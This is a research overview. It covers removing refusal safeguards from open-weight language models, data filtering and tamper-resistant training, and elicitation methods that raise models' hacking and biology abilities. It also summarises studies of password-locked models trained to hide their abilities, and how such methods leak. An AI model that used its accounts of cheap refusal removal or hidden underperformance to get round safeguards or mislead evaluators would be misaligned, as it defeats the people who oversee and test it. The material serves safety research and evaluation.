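| Knowledge the model never learned | Nowhere | Missing until someone supplies it |

Marking content as AI-generated matters for fraud and propaganda. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can mark everything its hosted model produces, but someone running an open-weight model can leave the marks out. Developers can build some marks into the weights, but further training can remove them.

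### How cheaply refusals are lost

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it to refuse dangerous requests, using far less data. This later training mostly changes whether the model will answer and leaves its knowledge largely intact, so a fairly small amount of further training can undo the refusal training.

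In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. OpenAI researchers did much the same to a much newer model, gpt-oss-120b, before its release, to see what an outsider could do (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). As part of a larger study of malicious fine-tuning, they gave the model extra training that brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. Such training can also change unrelated behaviour.

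Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of training it themselves. Casper and colleagues estimate that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. In a 2025 study, Bahrad Sokhansanj examined 8,608 online repositories of such "uncensored" models. That count overstates the number of distinct models, because people often repackage the same one in several formats. More than half of the repositories used a format designed for consumer hardware. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests and found that they complied with 80 per cent on average, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified ones.

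Users could probably remove a leaked model's refusals as quickly as an open-weight model's if the leaked model's design were public or easy to work out. Developers of open-weight models, and anyone planning for a leak, should assume that refusals will delay determined users by days at most. Refusals still stop a casual user who runs the unmodified model and asks an alarming question.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

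It is harder to add knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed mainly in how much biology they saw. For the strictest version, the researchers dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on risky biology, which removed about 8 per cent of documents. For a lighter version, they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that contained such terms. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

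The researchers tested the result with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological threats. The questions are not themselves dangerous, but a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. People had already found this test easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

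The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a finished model's internal handling of dangerous topics, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they had never learned.

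Filtering failed as a safeguard when the researchers supplied the missing facts. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well if the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped, because models with that defence couldn't use the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person could find any dangerous facts that a search tool can find without the model's help. That is only partly reassuring, since human experts are much better than novices at finding and judging technical material. A model that knows the field may have the same advantage over one that doesn't. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the research, they knew of no direct test of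 this advantage in large models.

### Why halving the data did little

OpenAI tried something milder with gpt-oss, reusing the filters for hazardous material it had built for GPT-4o and cutting several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To see whether the cut had mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but was trained without the cut. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't distort the scores. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

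The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If 200 documents in the training data mention a fact, halving the data leaves about 100, which is plenty for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. Their comparison was also cleaner because their models differed only in their training data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways that OpenAI has not described. But gpt-oss is far more capable than their models, and nobody has published a test of strict filtering on a model that capable. The OpenAI result is good evidence that partial filtering doesn't work, but weak evidence against filtering in general.

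Filtering works best for specialised knowledge found in a small share of documents. It does little to stop a model from being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, since neither requires rare knowledge. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because it overlaps with the knowledge of software used in ordinary programming and defensive security.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

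Training for 10,000 steps costs little, so an adversary who can manage the first hundred steps can usually manage the rest. The four attacks in the Deep Ignorance study took about 17 hours on two H200s, and Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one at about $50. Computing costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights a model uses for each token, so the same training would cost around $7,000 for a model that uses all of its trillion weights.

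The harder part may be finding the text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the text was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Assembling the dangerous material itself would take expertise that a novice lacks, and an expert would have less need of the model. But nobody has measured how good the material has to be for the training to work.

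This barrier disappears where the data are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Researchers use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

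The filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged, and the effect was larger in bigger models. But fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 accelerator and cost $47 to $79. The sequences came from a public database, so an outsider would not need the expert work that went into the text collection.

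### Tamper-resistant training

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to train away. Many use "unlearning", which suppresses a finished model's knowledge of a subject, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Developers often report that their new defences survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that the best of them lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

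A designer's own tests are weak evidence that a defence works, because the defence has to withstand every kind of attack and its designer can try only a few. Small changes to the attacker's settings or data can defeat a defence that seems strong. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) called careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

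The most promising recent result builds on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 113 million and about 1 billion weights. They first removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up a fifth of the text. Then, throughout pretraining, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. These steps repeatedly made the model worse at predicting medical text while it learned about other subjects.

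The test measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything.

| Approach, in the model with about 1 billion weights | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical words and word parts | 0.23 million |
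| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The new method's advantage over ordinary filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little loss in general performance. If that trend continued, it would matter a great deal for large models. But 2 million tokens is only about twenty books' worth of text, and medical papers are free online. The advantage also shrank as the attack went on, and by the end of the longest attacks the suppressed models did about as well on medical questions as those trained with word-level filtering. The figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance study, which used larger models and exam questions. Outsiders have not yet reported attacks on the method.

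### Protection against theft

Filtering could also protect a closed model after a theft, if the thief took a filtered version. But developers have a reason not to filter their models, since vaccine researchers and other legitimate customers may need the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. A thief who copied the weights but not the database would get a model without that knowledge. Some developers might instead train a full version for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else, but the full version would then be the obvious target for thieves.

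Preventing a copied file from running at all would be even safer. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to attempt this, mainly as steps before a full release. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, but attackers have reconstructed small missing portions, and nobody knows how well this method protects large models. The developer could also tie the model to particular secure chips, but every user would then need those chips. A third option is to encrypt the weights so that a computer can run the model without decrypting them. Current systems can do this in practice only for models with tens of millions of weights, and the trillion-weight model in the example above is at least ten thousand times larger.

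## How elicitation raises what a model can do

A model that no longer refuses a task may still do it badly, and how well it does depends partly on how someone runs it. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that earlier tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached at most 40 per cent on InterCode, a set of hacking exercises from a contest for high-school students. A team that included both of them then spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92 per cent with the same model.

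### The main techniques and what they need

Prompting changes only the text the model receives. A user might add a few solved examples, ask the model to work in steps or warn it against a mistake it keeps making. This takes time and patience but little skill.

A scaffold runs a model in a loop in which the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and adds the result to the next prompt, and the model responds with its next step. Many scaffolds also replace the older parts of the record with a summary, so that the model can keep working when the full record is too long for it to process at once. The user needs some programming skill or a copy of someone else's scaffold, and has to pay for many more tokens than a single answer would use.

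A user can also run the same model on a task many times and keep the best result. The user has to pay for the extra runs and needs some way to recognise a good result.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

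| Technique | What the user needs | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Access to the model and time to experiment | No |
| Tools and scaffolds | Programming skill or ready-made software; money for longer runs | No |
| Repeated attempts | Money for extra runs; a way to recognise success | No |
| Fine-tuning | Good examples or automatic scoring; hardware and training skills | Yes, unless a provider offers fine-tuning as a service |
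| Reading or altering the numbers inside the model as it runs | Knowledge of how the model works inside | Yes |

Most elicitation also works on hosted models. Having the weights still helps, because no provider can notice repeated attempts at a suspicious task and close the account. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

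### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2 per cent, 10 attempts give an 18 per cent chance of at least one success, 50 give about 64 per cent and 100 give about 87 per cent.

Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again. A model that always solves the same 2 of 100 exercises and never solves the other 98 has a success rate of 2 per cent after one try at each exercise, and still 2 per cent after 50. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI allow for this dependence by replacing k in the formula with k^α, where a lower α means that failures repeat more. If α were 0.5, 50 tries would count as about 7 independent ones, and the predicted chance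 of at least one success would fall from 64 per cent to 13.

The user also has to know which attempt worked. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that this is unusually easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't. A novice with 50 different answers to a laboratory problem might not know which one to believe.

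Some targets also change after a failed attempt. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a company's security staff may notice the intruder. Wei and colleagues allow their agent only one attempt in such settings, so an attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand on a practice copy of the target. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer, by contrast, can restore the program and start again as often as they like.

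### Longer attempts

A user can let one attempt run for longer instead of starting again. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five sets of tasks, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, and let the models submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

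Raising the token limit helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on research-level mathematics, while raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on a set of medical conversations. On a set of very hard exam questions, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 when it wasn't told. Someone who can't check the answers would therefore gain much less from a high token limit.

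Hacking is one of the fields where longer attempts help most. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the limit on each attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so even an individual could afford dozens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain from extra tokens by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more than older ones. The number of tokens needed rises steeply with the length of the task, from roughly thousands for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week,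 so a poorly funded user would be most limited on the longest tasks.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a test without a certain scaffold and 70 per cent with it, and that reaching 70 per cent without the scaffold would take five times as much training compute. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

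One of their real examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from using tools was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. The table gives some of the 2023 estimates of such gains.

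| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning in steps | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic | About 0.1% | No change |
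| An agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the one a trained checker rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, a gain of 5 improves performance on that test as much as another $400 million of training would. The fine-tuning needed for such a gain typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, or under $1 million here. Some techniques needed no fine-tuning, so even people who could never train a leading model can improve one.

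Davidson and colleagues took the figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain applies only to the tests used to measure it. For example, a calculator may make a model as good at arithmetic as one with 20 times the training, without improving its chemistry. Multiplying the gains from two techniques may overstate their combined effect, because both may fix the same mistakes.

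Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. Reasoning models, for example, are trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, put the compute-equivalent gain from this at around 10 on mathematics and science tests. It compared pairs of models, such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, in which one was believed to be a reasoning version of the other. In the Claude models it studied, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, which would mean a factor of about three each.

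Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models were related. The range for the Claude models was 1 to 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. Even so, anyone who downloads an open-weight reasoning model gets this gain without doing any work, and may have less to gain from their own efforts.

### Open contests and cheap improvements

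Petrov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, wanted to know whether outsiders would elicit more from AI models than a single evaluation team. In March 2025 they opened a hacking contest to AI agents as well as people, with $7,500 in prizes. The challenges involved code-breaking and working out what a program does. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best agent finished 20th.

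CAI, the top agent, solved 19 challenges, and its developers had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Another entrant solved the same number after spending 17 hours adapting existing tools. Palisade's agent, which was the ordinary programming assistant Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest, also solved 19. On problems that the model could already handle, the extra hours of work moved CAI up a few places on the leaderboard.

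In a harder contest later that month, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th of more than 8,000 teams, while Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. About two-thirds of the challenges involved connecting to other machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to do. Without CAI's result, an evaluator might have mistaken what was mostly a limitation of the scaffold for a limitation of the model.

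CAI's developers have since reported stronger results. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes CAI winning a $50,000 first prize in a contest where it solved 41 of 45 challenges, and calls contests of this type "a solved game" for good agents. These claims come from the company that makes CAI. The challenges also have known solutions and nobody defending the target, so they are easier than breaking into a well-run company.

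Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could do with a small budget and no help from a stronger model. They used an open-weight programming model with 32 billion weights and limited themselves to eight hours on one H100 accelerator, which would cost $32 at the hourly rental price of $4 used earlier. They tried more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, changes to the scaffold, and fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers. These methods raised the success rate on 36 InterCode exercises by more than 40 per cent of its starting value. A starting rate of 50 per cent, for instance, would have risen above 70 per cent.

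### Better scaffolds for small models

A strong model can also write the scaffold for a weak one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had several models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested it on 3,900 questions. Scaffolds by stronger models raised its accuracy sharply, and those it wrote for itself helped less. A scaffold is ordinary software, so the stronger model may not be needed after writing it. But the best scaffolds worked partly by exploiting regularities in the test questions, for example by passing puzzles with a fixed format to a conventional program. Real tasks are less regular, so the gains would probably be smaller.

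Researchers disagree about how long scaffolds will matter. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) studies agents that build machine-learning systems ("harness" is another word for scaffold). It hypothesises that developers now train models to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop, so a strong model does about as well with a basic scaffold as with a specialised one.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) suggests that training a model can't always replace giving it a scaffold. In the paper's experiments, models trained to reproduce what other models achieved with a scaffold did worse than scaffolded models of the same size, though larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds could narrow or close the gap. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a model that reasons only briefly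 can't carry out some searches that a scaffold can perform by calling that model repeatedly.

These findings are compatible if the basic loop and tools remain useful while specialised additions matter less as models improve. In that case, a hobbyist running a small model on a laptop would gain the most from a specialised scaffold, while a gang running the strongest open-weight model could probably use a standard one.

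### Hidden abilities and how few examples reveal them

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities a model already has, and it can also add new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" only for revealing existing abilities. The two effects are hard to tell apart in an ordinary model because nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

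Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided the problem by deliberately hiding models' abilities. They trained models of about 7 billion weights to perform at their full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A tester without the password would have thought such a model poor at the task. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning, without using the password.

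On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one subject often unlocked performance in other subjects too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

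The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model became better than that model but often stayed well short of its own best, however many examples it saw. Reinforcement learning, which needed only a way to mark answers right or wrong, also recovered most of the hidden ability on some tasks. It failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to learn from.

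Abilities hidden by a little fine-tuning may be easy to recover with a little more simply because the original fine-tuning was so light. To check this, the researchers tested very small models that they had locked from the start of training. Those models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still few. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had first trained the models to be good at these tasks. Abilities that a model has picked up incidentally may be harder to bring out.

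In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a model's hidden abilities harder to recover by adapting circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing and which O'Brien and colleagues also tested. Good prompts still recovered the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which means altering the numbers inside the model while it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden performance. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model may therefore miss abilities that someone with the weights could reach.

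These results don't show that a handful of examples can give a model knowledge it never had. In the Deep Ignorance experiments described earlier, models that had never seen the dangerous material remained resistant to learning it after training on far more text than that. But it isn't always clear whether knowledge is missing from a model or only hidden. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a biology model whose developers had left sensitive data out of its training. Researchers applied a simple statistical tool to the model's internal numbers and could predict the effects of mutations about as well as with a model trained on all the data.

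### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI published the most thorough public test of what an attacker could do with a particular open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. At $4 an hour, $1 million would pay for 250,000 H100 hours, about 30,000 times what Wei and colleagues used.

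The team mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals. For biology, the team also trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it public and private questions on biology and chemistry, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice has.

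The model's biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. On long written questions about biological threats, the published model refused every question and scored zero, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the human experts, who got about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help.

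OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search.

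For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 contest challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on those rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The team also tried five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to combine several steps. Neither gpt-oss, before or after the extra training, nor o3 completed any of them unless the team gave hints. OpenAI thought a human professional could complete all five.

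The hacking results improved so little because the original model had little hidden ability to elicit. It had never refused these tasks, and web searches turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. When the model failed, it was usually because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily or gave up too early, all of which OpenAI had already tried to train out of it. Other methods, including imitating a stronger model's solutions, added at most four points.

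The remaining option was to attempt each challenge repeatedly. Using the adjusted formula, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. A model with an independent 20 per cent chance on each try would need only seven. They call the estimate naive because it extends a fitted curve to many more tries than it was fitted to. They think a well-resourced group could make hundreds of attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

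The study has several limits, most of which OpenAI acknowledges:

- The training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
- The scaffolds were basic, although other researchers have had better results when one agent delegates work to others.
- The team did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out or cut from the original training.
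- Nobody gave the competing open-weight models the same fine-tuning, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them.
- Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, and some of the scores were noisy.

OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release. The result still credibly supports the narrow claim that this model, in August 2025, added little to what was already available, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning adds little in general. Wei and colleagues got a large improvement for about $32, but they started with an older model that had much less training as an agent, and their exercises were easier. How much an outsider can improve a model seems to depend on how much the developer has already done.

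### Later open-weight models

The open-weight models that outsiders can start from have improved a great deal since gpt-oss, though slowly at first. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest advance on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking. By July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that open-weight model on par in hacking with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February.

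AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model reached step 11 on average.

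*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced as an open-weight model in July 2026, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

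These scores aren't directly comparable with gpt-oss's score of zero, because OpenAI used different ranges. But completing an attack on a 32-step network even once is a clear advance on failing four "easy" ranges and a "medium" one. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 1 in 10 and its attempts were independent, it would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker could make that many attempts only against a similarly undefended network.

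Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' abilities and thinks its results slightly understate them.

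## How elicitation methods spread

Evaluators can't measure a model's dangerous abilities without first finding ways to bring them out. Those methods, and the other things that the tests produce, could also help people who want to use the abilities for harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, identify four kinds of hazardous information that this work creates:

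- Results. A test can show that a new kind of attack is possible, which might persuade a government or a well-funded group to start a weapons or hacking programme. Shevlane and colleagues mention the saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A lone attacker gains less, though published scores do show which open-weight model to download.
- Test datasets. Tasks that measure a dangerous skill can also teach it, so anyone able to fine-tune a model could train it on them.
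- Elicitation techniques. Anyone with a similar model could reuse the prompts, task descriptions or fine-tuning data that brought out its abilities.
- Trained models. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to be as dangerous as possible ends up with a dangerous model. Someone who obtained its weights would only have to run it, so a leak of this kind would help unskilled people the most.

A dataset can save an attacker a lot of work and money, as the cost of the one O'Brien and colleagues used against their own models suggests. A leaked test also becomes less useful, because a developer can train a model to pass it, deliberately or by accident, without making the model safer. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some tests private.

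Shevlane and colleagues also distinguish between applying a standard method to an existing model and inventing a new way to make models dangerous. An evaluator who does the first has done little that others couldn't do. The second is closer to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study it, and they think it may need very high security.

### Why a method is easier to copy than weights

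In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompts they gave an OpenAI model. The model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The sentence was short enough to remember, so anyone who heard about it could try it on another model the same day.

A scaffold is longer, but still tiny compared with a model. A thousand lines of code take up about 50 kilobytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry in 4 milliseconds. The 500-gigabyte model in the earlier example would take about 11 hours. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore do not protect against the theft of a method.

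Elicitation methods often work on several models because developers train their models on similar text and for similar tasks. Someone with a scaffold for one model can usually connect it to another with small changes. Fine-tuning has to start again on each new model, but the same examples and procedure may work. Some methods transfer badly, especially prompts that depend on one model's quirks and scaffolds built around the format of one test.

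A new method can also improve models that people already have. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much it gained from reasoning in steps. If a developer publishes a model's weights after careful tests and someone finds a better way to use the model a year later, the developer can't recall the copies.

### How valuable the know-how is and how it leaks

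Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. The term covers elicitation techniques but not datasets or trained models. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms are two years ahead of a rival's needs an eighth as much computing power for the same performance.

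Elicitation methods are the part of this know-how that small groups can most easily use, but they can lose their value quickly. For example, telling a reasoning model to work in steps adds little now that developers train these models to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time a secret stays valuable its shelf life, and say it may be only weeks for some insights and years for others.

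One study consulted 20 specialists in AI and security and listed 44 routes by which insights might leak. The specialists thought even an amateur in RAND's lowest tier of attacker could feasibly use several of these, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tricks that persuade staff to reveal information. These routes work mainly because the developer has made a mistake. The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of real leaks, but they suggest that someone with no realistic chance of stealing a leading model's weights might still obtain a method.

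The specialists worried most about people leaking ideas. An employee can accidentally give away an important idea in a conference talk, at a party, or by working on a laptop in a café where others can see the screen. A company's own AI assistant may also reveal the idea if it can search files that the person asking isn't allowed to see. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how a product behaves, as they could with the general idea of reasoning models.

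Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing information so that few people know all of it. At RAND's second security level, only the teams that need the information receive it. The third level adds formal divisions between projects and monitoring for insider threats, and the fourth allows remote work only from approved places. At the fifth, employees who handle the most sensitive insights can't work remotely, and the company may provide living quarters on site. The specialists disagreed about whether the strictest measures justified the harm to research. Dividing information about elicitation can also prevent evaluators from comparing methods, which makes them more likely to underestimate a model.

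A thief may find it hard to sell a stolen method, because buyers will want to know what it is before they pay and won't need to pay once they know. A seller can get around this by demonstrating the results or renting out a service that uses the method. Someone who just wants other people to have it can post it online.

### Weights, a method or both

The table compares three people who might benefit from a leak. A "special" method here means one that isn't public.

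| | Leaked weights, no special method | Special method, ordinary open-weight model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | A stronger model than the public has, used in ordinary ways | A public model that does better than usual | A stronger model that performs close to its best |
| Running costs | A large rented server, and perhaps new software for a private design | Often lower, since the holder can choose a model that suits their hardware | A large server, plus any extra attempts or fine-tuning |
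| As public models improve | The advantage shrinks | The holder can move the method to a newer model | The weights lose their advantage, but the method may remain useful |

Compute-equivalent gain, introduced in the last section, gives a rough way to compare leaked weights with elicitation methods. Suppose a leaked model has had the equivalent of 10 times as much training as the best open-weight model, and a method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a certain task. For that task, using the method on the open-weight model is equivalent to giving that model 5 times as much training. Using it on the leaked model is equivalent to giving the open-weight model 50 times as much, provided the method works equally well on both models.

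Someone with both a leaked model's weights and an elicitation method has little advantage over someone with the weights alone if the developer has already trained the model to do what the method does. However, AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones from longer attempts at hacking tasks, so some methods may help stronger models more.

Someone with leaked weights can also use public tools and elicitation methods. In the hacking contests described earlier, an ordinary programming assistant matched a specialised scaffold on the easier challenges but fell well behind on the harder ones. Specialised methods would therefore probably matter most on hard tasks.

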